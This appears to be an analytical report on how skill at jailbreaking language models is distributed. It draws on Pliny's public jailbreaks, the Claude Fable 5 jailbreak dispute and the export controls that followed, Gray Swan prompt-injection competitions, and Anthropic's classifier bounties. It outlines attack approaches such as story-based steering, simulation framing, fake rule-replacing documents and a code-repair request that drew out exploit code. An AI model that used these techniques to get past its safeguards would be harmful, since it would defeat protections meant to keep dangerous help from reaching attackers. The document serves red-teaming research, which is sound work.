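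In the interview, Pliny said that, as far as he knew, no developer had ever fully patched one of his jailbreaks. He said a few more tries or a small change of wording usually got a prompt working again after it seemed to have stopped. VentureBeat, however, reported that OpenAI had patched the GPT-4o prompt. Later events favour Pliny's account, because GPT-4o was still vulnerable 16 days after he first jailbroke it. On 29 May 2024, he released a customised version of ChatGPT with a jailbreak built in. OpenAI took that version down within hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Godmode' GPT-4o jailbreak released by hacker*.

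Pliny is much more willing to publish than most professional red teamers. He posts screenshots and prompts on X, and by August 2025 more than 10,000 GitHub users had starred, or bookmarked, his public collection of jailbreak prompts. OpenAI announced a $500,000 red-teaming challenge when it released gpt-oss, and Gülen noted that Pliny had probably hurt his chances of a prize by posting his jailbreak publicly. A jailbreaker who wanted the money would have kept the jailbreak private, so it would be missing from the table.

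He sees this as a public service that helps developers find flaws, and hopes it will persuade them that guardrails are largely futile. He told VentureBeat that AI companies had contacted him and were "quite impressed". He also said that he had received warnings but no bans, and that he did contract work, including some red teaming. He still decides each time whether to publish, and in July 2026 he withheld one technique.

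### Other repeat finders

Persistent jailbreakers were active before Pliny became well known. One of the first famous jailbreaks was DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", a prompt meant to make ChatGPT ignore its safety rules. In *"Do Anything Now"*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared online between December 2022 and December 2023. They identified 131 communities of jailbreak prompts and found 28 user accounts that had kept refining them for more than 100 days.

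Those 28 accounts show that a small number of people kept working on jailbreaks long after a casual user would have stopped. This is evidence of unequal effort but not of unequal skill, because someone can spend 100 days making small changes to a prompt that others could have written in an afternoon. An account is also not necessarily one person, and the data exclude people who never shared their prompts.

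Shen and colleagues also found that the five most effective prompts had an attack success rate of 95 per cent against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and that the earliest of these had been online for more than 240 days. For much of that first year, safeguards were weak enough that a user with no skill could jailbreak the models by copying a prompt from a web page.

More recently, security companies have become repeat jailbreakers. AIM Intelligence has claimed jailbreaks of both Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. NeuralTrust's method for GPT-5 uses a story to steer the model gradually over a conversation, and the company used it against earlier models too. Security Boulevard reported that NeuralTrust had introduced the core of the technique in late June 2025, more than a month before GPT-5 came out. Because these successes are credited to teams, we can't tell from them whether one talented employee did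 most of the work.

### Rare skill or weak safeguards

Most of the fast jailbreaks reused existing methods. Pliny adapted an approach used on earlier OpenAI models, and NeuralTrust used a method it had already tested. The researcher who attacked Astra started with a technique that hides a harmful goal inside a harmless-looking task, taken from a paper presented at a 2025 academic conference, and combined it with four others that AGI Agent did not name. These are cases of transfer, in which a jailbreak works on a model other than the one it was made for. When an old method transfers, the time to a jailbreak mostly reflects whether the developer has fixed a known weakness, because the skilled work of inventing the method was done earlier, perhaps by somebody else.

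Pliny's ranking of models also suggests that GPT-4o was jailbroken quickly because its defenses were weak. He told VentureBeat that it was among the easiest models to jailbreak, along with Google's Gemini Pro and Anthropic's Haiku. The hardest were those that limited the kinds of input users could give, such as voice-only systems, and those with strict filters that wiped the whole conversation. If he is right, the GPT-4o jailbreak, the best-timed in the table, is weak evidence of rare ability, because many others might have managed it that week but would have had little reason to post a second one.

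AIM Intelligence also blamed the design of Opus 4.6, claiming that the model refused only 14 per cent of requests about AI safety research, down from about 60 per cent, and that this change made its jailbreak possible. AIM Intelligence took the figures from Anthropic's published documentation, so other attackers could have noticed the same weakness. But AIM Intelligence's account of how its attack worked is as hard to check as its claim of 30 minutes.

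Pliny's repeated success over a year and a half is the best public evidence that some jailbreakers have rare skill. It suggests a lasting advantage over the typical user, who presumably could not do the same. It doesn't show how large his advantage is over other experienced jailbreakers, or that he was usually first, since Gülen reported only that he succeeded within hours or days. Reporters know his account and may check it before anyone else's, so an equally fast but less famous person could go unnoticed.

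It would help most to know how many attackers failed, because public posts look much the same whether few or many did. NeuralTrust and SPLX's speed would be impressive if they had been the only ones to succeed among 200 experienced attackers on GPT-5's first day. If only five had tried and four had succeeded, it would mainly show that GPT-5 was easy to break.

A quick jailbreak is also stronger evidence of rare skill when the model is harder to break. Even a random search can break Grok 4.5, so a quick jailbreak of it would be weak evidence. An equally quick jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would be stronger evidence, because FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of either, but only if the jailbreak were universal and came with proof that someone else could check.

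## Claude Fable 5: a jailbreak claim within two days and a suspended model

US export controls took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026, three days after its public release. During those three days Pliny, who had a long record of quick jailbreaks, posted what he called a jailbreak of the model, and Anthropic disputed the claim. But Anthropic and the news outlets that covered the controls attributed them to a different finding, by researchers at Amazon. Based on the published evidence, neither finding was a universal jailbreak.

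### What Anthropic knew on 9 June

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June alongside Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards and was released only to vetted organisations. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic wrote in its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that an external bounty programme had produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing.

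Most of that testing was on a different model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes public and private testing run with the company Gray Swan. In the public part, people attacked Opus 4.8 fitted with safeguards similar to Fable 5's. By 5 June they had made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimated took "on the order of 1,000 hours". That is about 36 seconds per attempt, so many were probably quick retries. They found two jailbreaks that each worked on a single task, both among the simpler ones. Private testers made 2,000 submissions against Fable 5 itself, and none succeeded. Anthropic then began paying the private testers by the hour, partly to keep them interested.

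The participants also had handicaps that a real attacker would not. They couldn't connect their own software directly to the model, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they couldn't rewind a conversation after the classifiers blocked it.

Even without these handicaps, 1,000 hours of failed attempts would not rule out a universal jailbreak. If participants found universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of one every 333 hours, they would have a 5 per cent chance (e⁻³) of finding none in 1,000 hours. The bounty result is therefore fairly good evidence against a faster rate, but not against a slower one. At one every 333 hours, 10,000 similar people each spending an hour on Fable 5 on release day would have found about 30 universal jailbreaks.

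Anthropic expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. It also disclosed that AISI had already made progress towards a universal jailbreak. Within a few hours, AISI's testers had got the model to answer individual questions about offensive hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, but they could not reliably get it through a long task. So even if Pliny's claim was correct, he was not the first outsider to get something past Fable 5's safeguards.

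### Pliny's claim and Anthropic's reply

Pliny announced on X that he had "liberated" Fable 5, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. He said he had used several AI agents in the attack, and he posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives. He also published what he said was the model's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model.

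Anthropic told SecurityWeek that Pliny had bypassed the model's own refusals, which is possible with nearly every language model, but not the classifiers. It said that some of the outputs did not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. The company also reviewed recent use of the model and found no sign that anyone had got truly dangerous material past its safeguards.

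The outputs from another model may have come from Opus 4.8, which takes over when a classifier blocks a request. If so, those screenshots would show the safeguards working. This is only a guess, because SecurityWeek did not report which model Anthropic meant.

The claim did not meet Anthropic's definition of a universal jailbreak, which is any prompt, script or software that lets a user interact with the model as if it had no safeguards. Pliny's screenshots covered several topics, but there were too few to establish a universal jailbreak, and they did not show the model carrying out a long hacking task. Fable 5's new classifiers were not designed to block content about psychological manipulation. A leaked system prompt would not count either, since Anthropic publishes its system prompts and does not try to stop people from extracting them.

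Anthropic had an obvious interest in dismissing the claim, and only Anthropic could check its usage records. But some outside testing is consistent with its account. In a test whose results Anthropic itself published, an unnamed partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on single requests for help with cyberattacks, and Fable 5 complied with none. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) covers automated attacks based on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, most of which both models resisted. Fixed disguises almost never worked, and most of the successes came from attacks that adapted as they went. Someone as persistent as Pliny could plausibly have got a few forbidden answers, but he is much less likely to have found a way to get nearly all of them.

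### Amazon's finding

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to the text in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), the company would need a licence before giving any "foreign person" access to Fable or Mythos, wherever that person was. This included foreign nationals in the United States, some of whom worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

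Lutnick did not explain what prompted the letter. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a possible narrow jailbreak. The Wall Street Journal soon reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials about work by Amazon researchers. The researchers had used Fable 5 to get information that could help with cyberattacks, according to a summary in The Next Web's *Amazon’s CEO reportedly triggered the government crackdown* (2026). Anthropic confirmed in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, that the government imposed the controls after learning of a report by Amazon researchers.

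Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, reviewed the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. Based on her account, Fortune (2026) reported that the technique was a three-word request to repair some code. Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic argued that this gave attackers nothing new. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. Moussouris told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report, according to *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

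The demonstration is still awkward for Anthropic, because its published list of uses that Fable 5's classifiers should block includes developing exploits. Amazon's researchers seem to have got something past a safeguard, and the disagreement is about whether that mattered. On Anthropic's draft severity scale, a jailbreak that adds nothing to an attacker's existing tools gets the lowest grade, however easy it is to use. But Anthropic published the scale after the dispute, so it isn't a neutral test of who was right.

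Some accounts made the finding sound more serious. RANE's *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026) described a reported jailbreak that gave access to Mythos 5 and raised White House concern about China. Anthropic's tests support only a narrower finding, a way around one of Fable 5's safeguards. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, readers could easily mistake this for access to everything Mythos 5 can do.

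### The legal basis

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, which the government uses to tell a particular company it needs an export licence. Harvard Law Review places it under Part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations. Lutnick also relied on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

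The part of the regulations he used concerns foreign military intelligence and names specific countries, including China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown wrote in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that using those grounds for a licence requirement covering every foreign person was unprecedented. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. It is also unsettled whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's question.

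Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau that administers export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not have to (S&P Global, 2026). An interagency review might have tested Amazon's finding against other models, as Anthropic later did, before the government acted.

### What changed before access returned

The government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. On 30 June, Lutnick wrote to tell Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for either model, as reported in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The controls had lasted 18 days, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July.

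By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also raised more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging. Its benefit is less clear. When it blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic had found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities, so for requests like Amazon's the classifier may mostly change which model answers.

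According to Anthropic, testers from the Commerce Department's AI centre examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. If so, the safeguards were already strong when Lutnick sent his first letter, and the new classifier only partly explains why he changed his mind. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, and quick notice of significant jailbreaks. It is unclear how much each of these influenced his decision.

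As far as Anthropic's account shows, none of this was a response to Pliny. Anthropic designed the new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report, and it understood that only one potential jailbreak had been shared with officials. The methods also differed, since Pliny used several AI agents to get answers on many subjects, while Amazon's researchers made a plain request about code. Officials may have seen Pliny's post and become more willing to believe Amazon, but the only evidence for this is the timing.

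### Rare skill or different standards

The results of the bounty programme, Pliny's attack and Amazon's research are hard to compare because the people involved had different goals.

| | Bounty programme | Pliny | Amazon researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model attacked | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Fable 5, though Anthropic said some outputs came from elsewhere | Fable 5 |
| Evidence of success | Completed hacking tasks | Screenshots of answers | Vulnerabilities found in code |
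| Result | No universal jailbreak, two single-task jailbreaks | Answers on at least four subjects | Several vulnerabilities and one exploit demonstration |
| Reported effort | About 1,000 hours in the public part | Unknown | Unknown |

The bounty's stricter standard explains the results better than a difference in skill. If Pliny had quickly found what the bounty participants missed, that would fit a population where one expert finds nearly everything. But his screenshots would not have won the bounty. Participants had to make the model do the essential work in tasks such as exploiting a vulnerability or building ransomware, while three of the four subjects in Pliny's reported screenshots were not about hacking. A participant could have failed at the bounty for weeks and still been able to produce similar screenshots.

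Anthropic also applied different standards to its own bounty and to Amazon's finding. The bounty tested whether the safeguards would hold, so Anthropic chose tasks that Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete. That way, a participant's failure would reflect the safeguards and not the model's lack of ability. A participant could therefore succeed without getting anything that an older model couldn't provide. In its reply to Amazon, Anthropic instead considered whether a safeguard failure would help an attacker, and it dismissed the finding largely because older models could do the same. Both questions matter, but Amazon's exploit demonstration might have counted as a single-task success if the same task had been in the bounty.

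Trajectory Labs, a company that tested the safeguards for Anthropic, provided better evidence that the bounty participants missed something. Its team got Opus 4.8, with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's, to exploit a vulnerability in the Firefox browser. The bounty participants' only two successes were on simpler tasks. The target and the standard were similar in both cases, so the difference in results probably reflects the attackers and their circumstances. Skill is one possible reason, but Trajectory Labs also used custom software and spent five days adapting a method it had developed against an earlier version of the safeguards.

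The Amazon case is poor evidence of rare skill because almost anyone could have typed the request. It had large consequences because Amazon's chief executive could take it directly to the Treasury Secretary.

Pliny's case is harder to interpret because, even if his claim was correct, nobody knows how many other people could have got the same answers. Running his method on the bounty's tasks would at least show whether he had found something the participants had missed, provided someone other than Pliny or Anthropic marked the results.

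## How success is distributed in competitions and bounty programmes

Organisers of competitions and bounty programmes count failed attempts as well as successful ones, which nobody does for jailbreaks posted on social media. In the competition with the best data on individuals, 50 of the 464 participants made about 88 per cent of the attempts and about 88 per cent of the successful attacks, which is better evidence of unequal effort than of unequal skill. Tests of stronger safeguards come closer to measuring rare skill, but they produce too few successes to show how unevenly that skill is spread.

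### Fifty people and 88 per cent of the successes

Gray Swan ran the competition for three weeks and offered $40,000 in prizes. The targets were AI agents, models that use software tools on a user's behalf. Participants hid instructions in something the agent would read, such as an email or a code file, and tried to make the agent do something harmful without the user noticing. This attack, called indirect prompt injection, differs from a jailbreak because the attacker hijacks someone else's request instead of asking for forbidden help. But both need wording that gets a model to ignore its training, so the skills probably overlap.

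Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, counted 271,588 attempts against 13 models and 8,648 successes, or about one success in every 31 attempts. They report that the top 50 users account for approximately 88 per cent of the activity on every measure. Applying that share to the totals gives these estimates:

| | Top 50 participants | Other 414 participants |
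|---|---|---|
| Attempts per person | about 4,800 | about 80 |
| Successes per person | about 150 | about 2.5 |
| Successes per 100 attempts | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The average member of the top 50 had about 60 times as many successes as the average member of the rest, but also made about 60 times as many attempts. If the top 50 had been three times as likely to succeed on each attempt, their 88 per cent of the attempts would have produced about 96 per cent of the successes. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. The shares support that claim only if "skilled" means making more attempts, rather than being more likely to succeed on each one.

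The top 50 do not seem to have been more selective about which attempts they submitted, either. Participants could try an attack as often as they liked before asking the organisers' software to judge it, and they submitted about one attempt in four. The top 50 made about 88 per cent of the submissions, which matches their share of both attempts and successes. They therefore submitted about the same fraction of their attempts as everyone else, and about the same fraction of their submissions succeeded.

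These numbers could still conceal some difference in skill. The 88 per cent is approximate, and if the true shares were 86 per cent of attempts and 90 per cent of successes, the top 50 would have been about one and a half times as likely as everyone else to succeed on each attempt. The 50 people with the most successes may also not be the 50 with the most attempts. Somebody who succeeded 100 times in 500 attempts would be exceptionally skilled, but would not stand out when the shares of attempts and successes are calculated separately.

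Better attackers may also have chosen harder targets. The attack success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers hid the models' names, but participants could switch freely between models and would soon have noticed which were difficult. Anyone who spent the whole competition on Opus 4.5 and succeeded 3.2 per cent of the time would have looked ordinary in the overall figures, despite succeeding about six times as often as the average attacker of that model.

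The choice of task also had a large effect on success rates in an earlier Gray Swan competition. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded more than 60,000 times. Attacks hidden in outside material succeeded 27 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for attacks typed directly into the chat. Two equally skilled participants could therefore have had very different success rates if they chose different kinds of attack.

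Zou and colleagues do not break down their main results by participant, but their prize rules may have helped concentrate effort among a few people. Part of the $171,800 prize pool went to the people with the most successes, which gives those near the top of the leaderboard a good reason to keep going and those near the bottom a good reason to quit. A small early lead, whether from skill or luck, can then grow into a large difference in attempts. People who find the task easy are also probably more willing to spend a fortnight on it.

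In the later competition, successes against each model rose roughly in line with attempts, as the rate model's assumption of a constant rate predicts, at least for the group as a whole. Participants neither ran out of ideas nor got much better over time. Against a few models, however, successes came faster after several thousand attempts, possibly because somebody found an effective attack and reused it.

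### Four authors of reusable attacks

The best evidence of unusual ability in the competition comes from attacks that worked across scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of successful attacks that had nearly the same wording and worked in at least three scenarios. Four people each wrote every attack in one group, and nine people contributed to the fifth.

| General approach | Scenarios | Models | Attacks | Authors |
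|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretending that the situation is a simulation | 21 | 9 | 63 | 1 |
| Formal document that claims to replace the rules | 8 | 5 | 11 | 1 |
| Formatted list of overriding rules | 7 | 6 | 18 | 1 |
| Invented settings for the model's behaviour | 5 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Harmless opening followed by instructions | 3 | 9 | 19 | 9 |

The four single-author groups are the largest by number of scenarios, though not by number of attacks. Dziemian and colleagues call these attacks universal, but even the most widely effective one worked in only 21 of the 41 scenarios, well short of the vast majority of requests that a universal jailbreak has to cover.

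Only one person found an attack that worked with minor changes in half the scenarios, though dozens of others made thousands of attempts. Effort alone does not seem to have been enough to find it. One person's success also visibly affected the totals, since the discovery of widely effective attacks coincided with sharp rises in successes against Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1.

The search method makes single authorship look more remarkable than it is. People tend to reuse their own wording, so a search for similar wording will find groups of attacks by one author. If ten people expressed the same idea in ten different ways, the method might put them in ten groups or miss them. An author who tries the same text against every model and scenario will also find more places where it works than one who tries it twice. Dziemian and colleagues add that participants may have arrived at similar attacks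 because they already knew the same techniques.

Reusable attacks also make the number of successes a poor measure of inventiveness. In the earlier competition, one short template worked on 58 per cent of the behaviours tested on Gemini 1.5 Flash, with only the harmful task changed each time. A participant who had that template could get dozens of successes in an afternoon with a single idea. Counting distinct methods would measure skill better, if the judges could agree on which methods are distinct.

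### Does 88 per cent imply a power law?

Dziemian and colleagues refer to a Pareto distribution of contributions. If they mean it literally, the 88 per cent figure is enough to calculate the exponent. With a lowest contribution of 1 and an exponent α greater than 1, a share *x*^(−α) of people contribute more than *x*, and together they account for a share *x*^(1−α) of the total. Combining the two expressions gives

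share of the total from the top fraction *p* = *p*^(1 − 1/α)

The top 50 of 464 are a fraction of 0.108, so 0.108^(1 − 1/α) = 0.88. Then 1 − 1/α = ln 0.88 / ln 0.108, or about 0.057, so α is about 1.06. This distribution would be extremely unequal. In the Pareto population used earlier to illustrate the threshold model, with an exponent of 1.5, the same top fraction would account for only 48 per cent of the total.

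The exponent looks precise, because any share between 85 and 90 per cent would give a value between about 1.05 and 1.08. But the calculation assumes a power law and so can't be evidence for one. Very different distributions can also give the top 50 people 88 per cent of the total:

| Assumed distribution | Share of the top 50 | Share of the top 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto with exponent 1.06 | 88% | 77% |
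| Lognormal, with a standard deviation of 2.4 on the log scale | 88% | 55% |
| Two groups, with equal contributions inside each group | 88% | 9% |

In a lognormal distribution, the logarithms of the contributions follow a bell curve. It is also heavy-tailed, but its tail eventually falls faster than a power law's. The third distribution consists of 50 people who each made about 4,800 attempts and 414 who each made about 80, so it has no long tail.

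Knowing the share of the top five people would help a lot to distinguish these possibilities. A proper test would fit several distributions to all the participants' totals and check which one best matches the most active people. Even then, a sample of 464 people includes only a few in the far tail, where a power law and a lognormal differ most.

A pure power law with this exponent is also implausible. It would give the top one person in 464 about 70 per cent of the total, or roughly 190,000 attempts. Over the two weeks covered by the published figures, that is one attempt every six seconds, day and night, through a web page. The formula also describes a very large population. Groups of only 464 people drawn from it would usually lack its most extreme members, so their top 50 would typically account for about two thirds of the total. The 88 per cent usefully describes how concentrated the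 activity was, but it is not a reliable basis for predicting how active or successful the best attacker in a larger crowd would be.

Whatever its exact shape, the distribution reflects how often people tried as much as how often they succeeded. An exponent of 1.06 for successes would be evidence of heavy-tailed skill only if people had made similar numbers of attempts, and they clearly did not.

### Lessons from software bug bounties

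Companies paid outsiders to report flaws in ordinary software long before they paid for jailbreaks. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a platform that connects companies with security researchers. They found that a researcher can expect to find only a limited number of bugs in any one programme, so a single expert would not be expected to find nearly all of them.

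In their mathematical model, earnings can be heavy-tailed even when the number of finds is not. If a researcher who has found one bug has a 50 per cent chance of finding a second, then a 50 per cent chance of a third, and so on, only about one researcher in a thousand will find ten more. The tail is thin because each additional bug halves the number of people who get that far. But if each bug pays 1.5 times as much as the previous one, total earnings follow a power law with an exponent of ln 2 / ln 1.5, or about 1.7. A leaderboard ranked by prize money could therefore make researchers look much more unequal than a count of their finds would.

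Anthropic's bounties also pay more for jailbreaks that get the model to answer more of the forbidden questions. A person who earns five times as much as another has not necessarily shown five times the skill.

Maillart and colleagues also found that the number of bugs grew more than proportionally with the number of researchers in a programme. Their preferred explanation is that each researcher has a slightly different mix of skills and so finds bugs that others miss. The pattern could also arise because large, complicated products have more bugs and attract more researchers. If their explanation is right, a large crowd is useful partly because its members' skills vary, and not only because it is more likely to include an exceptional researcher.

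A company fixing its software needs to find as many bugs as it can, whereas an attacker needs only one good jailbreak. Variety among participants therefore helps them in different ways. Someone with average skill but an unusual background may find a bug that everyone else would have missed. In jailbreaking, that person matters most if their approach works on a safeguard that has stopped everyone else.

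Most discoveries came within weeks of a programme's launch, and the discovery rate then fell roughly in proportion to *t*^(−0.4), where *t* is the time since launch. At ten weeks, the rate would be about 40 per cent of its level at one week. Maillart and colleagues explain this partly by incentives. Each new bug is harder to find, and the larger reward does not make up for the extra difficulty, so researchers do better by moving to a newer programme.

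Jailbreakers may crowd around new AI models for similar reasons. A new release has fresh weaknesses, and whoever breaks it first gets more attention. Many of the hours people ever spend attacking a model may therefore come in its first few days, which would help explain why public jailbreaks appear so quickly, even if no attacker is exceptionally skilled.

### A contest that a third of the players finished

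In September 2025, HackerOne and Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training company, ran a ten-day contest with 11 challenges. Players had to trick AI systems into giving up protected information or making bad decisions. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that 72 of the 217 active players, about a third, solved every challenge, and that the median player solved ten.

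In the Gray Swan competition, the top 50 participants produced 88 per cent of the successes. The top 23 players here were about the same fraction of active participants, but they would have produced at most 14 per cent of the solutions even if each of them had solved everything. At first sight, this is strong evidence against the idea that only a few people can break safeguards.

The main reason for the difference is that nobody could score more than 11. A player who barely solved the last challenge got the same score as one who could have solved a challenge a hundred times as hard, so an easy test like this cannot show a tail of skill above its maximum score. In the Gray Swan competition, by contrast, participants could keep adding successes by changing the attack, the model or the scenario.

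Contest results can hide large differences in how skill is distributed, as the two imaginary populations from the threshold model show. In the heavy-tailed Pareto population, 35 per cent of people have a skill score above 2, while in the thin-tailed normal population, 34 per cent have a score above 3.4. If the hardest challenge had a difficulty of 2 for the first population and 3.4 for the second, about a third of each would finish the contest. The organisers would see nearly the same result, even though the best of 1,000 people would typically be dozens of times as skilled as the average in the Pareto population and about twice as skilled in the normal one.

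The definition of an active player also makes the contest look easier than it was. Of the 504 people who registered, Bozdemir and colleagues counted as active only the 217 who solved at least one challenge. This excludes people who tried and solved nothing, as well as those who never started, so the 98 per cent success rate on the easiest challenge is almost guaranteed. Of all registrants, 14 per cent finished the contest, but that figure is probably too low because many of them never tried. The published figures are also sometimes for players and sometimes for teams, so some of the 72 finishers may be teams.

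The contest provides some evidence of lasting differences between players. The final challenge required several steps, and only 74 players solved it. Going by Bozdemir and colleagues' figures, 123 players solved all ten of the other challenges, and 72 of them (59 per cent) also solved the final one. Of the other 47 players who attempted it, two (about 4 per cent) succeeded. If success were mostly luck, results on the other ten challenges would not predict results on the final one so well.

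Effort could account for part of this gap, because a player with the time to solve ten challenges may also have had more time for the eleventh. But half of the players solved their first challenge within about 20 minutes of opening one. The contest is good evidence that many interested people can beat simple guardrails, and weak evidence that a smaller group is consistently better at complicated ones. It contains almost no information about how good the best of that group are.

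### Anthropic's two tests of classifier guards

Anthropic's tests of its classifier guards have the opposite problem, since nearly everyone failed the full task. Sharma and colleagues ran the first test as a bounty programme on HackerOne, with ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They invited 405 of 800 applicants, chosen for experience, available time and ethical judgement. They counted 183 as active, meaning each had sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times.

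Over two months, participants submitted 113 reports of possible jailbreaks, and none was universal. Nine reports contained answers to more than six of the ten questions with half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. When Sharma and colleagues required detail similar to the unprotected model's, no report had more than five successful answers.

More than 30 reports contained a successful answer to the easiest question, but only four had one for the hardest. With the same people, skills and safeguard, success would therefore have looked fairly common if the programme had used only the easiest question, and very rare if it had used only the hardest.

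Many of the highest-scoring participants were also better at exploiting the marking scheme than at getting past the safeguard. Some reworded a question until it seemed harmless, and others got the model to write very long answers that picked up marks through length alone. Sharma and colleagues believe that many of these answers would have been much less useful than those of an unprotected model. Ranking participants by score would therefore mix skill at jailbreaking with skill at exploiting the marking scheme.

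The second test was a public demonstration that ran from 3 to 10 February 2025. Participants had to pass eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, 339 people passed the first level, and participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged that only one of the four, a team of two people, had a universal jailbreak. A second entrant's jailbreak was borderline, because it needed parts of an answer in the prompt and substantial changes for some questions. The other two passed every level without a universal jailbreak.

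Readers might conclude that the public included a rare expert whom the invited programme had missed. That is possible, but the two tests differed in too many ways for a direct comparison:

| | Invited programme | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard | Early prototype that refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic | Later test of the technique, on chemical weapons only |
| Questions | Ten, on four kinds of weapon | Eight, on chemical weapons |
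| Participants | 183 active, from 405 invited | 339 who passed the first level |
| Length | Two months | Seven days |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours | 3,700 hours |
| Grading | Score of at least half that of an unprotected model | Automated comparison with an unprotected model's answer |
| Feedback | Mostly one retry after each submission | Automated grader that participants could use repeatedly |
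| Prizes | Up to $15,000 for each report | $10,000 for the first to pass, $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak |

The feedback in the demonstration made the task easier, because participants could change an attack, check the result with the grader and try again straight away. Anthropic pointed out that somebody trying to make a weapon would have no grader and would have to test the instructions in practice. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout the week, whereas in normal use it could have investigated people who repeatedly set them off.

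The timing is hard to interpret because Anthropic announced the prizes only on 5 February, two days after the demonstration began. The winners may have needed most of a week to find their jailbreaks, or they may have started only when Anthropic offered money.

Even if the two tests had been identical, the difference between no universal jailbreaks and one would be very weak evidence that one group was more skilled. If both groups found universal jailbreaks at an average rate of one every 3,700 hours, the chance of finding none in 4,720 hours would be e^(−4,720/3,700), or about 28 per cent.

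A single success is also useless for measuring concentration. The demonstration produced only one universal jailbreak, so the winning team's share was 100 per cent, and it would have been the same if a team of average skill had got lucky. The four entrants who passed every level are only slightly more informative, since 339 equally able people, each with a 1.2 per cent chance, would also produce four winners on average.

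### Bounties on later safeguards

Anthropic ran further bounty programmes as it improved the classifiers, with maximum payments of $25,000 to $35,000. Cunningham and colleagues counted a weakness as high-risk if an attack got the model to answer more than five of eight questions in half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Safeguard | Queries | High-risk weaknesses | Weaknesses per million queries |
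|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 19 |
| Exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the request | 226,000 | 2 | 9 |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 9 |
| Production system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 5 |

The first row covers a later test of the same basic safeguard as in the invited programme, which Anthropic had since set to refuse far fewer harmless requests. Participants found four jailbreaks that got answers to every question at half the detail, after an average of 27 hours of work by their own estimates. They found one more against the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours. The earlier failure of 183 people was a poor guide to how later participants would do against the same kind of defence, though the looser settings and larger prizes probably helped them.

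Participants found no universal jailbreak of the production system in about 1,736 hours, and the only high-risk weakness took 30 hours to find. Cunningham and colleagues describe this system as the most robust of the four, and its rate of weaknesses is the lowest, but the counts are small. If it had been only as strong as the two-stage system, 198,000 queries would have produced 1.7 high-risk weaknesses on average, with a 48 per cent chance of one or none. If it had been only as strong as the oldest system in the table, that chance would still have been about 12 per cent.

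These calculations assume that weaknesses are found independently of one another. If one skilled participant found several of the 13 weaknesses in the oldest system, the comparison is even less certain, because the result would depend on whether that person also attacked the newer one. An anonymised list of which participant found each weakness would be more useful for predicting the next programme's results than a more precise rate.

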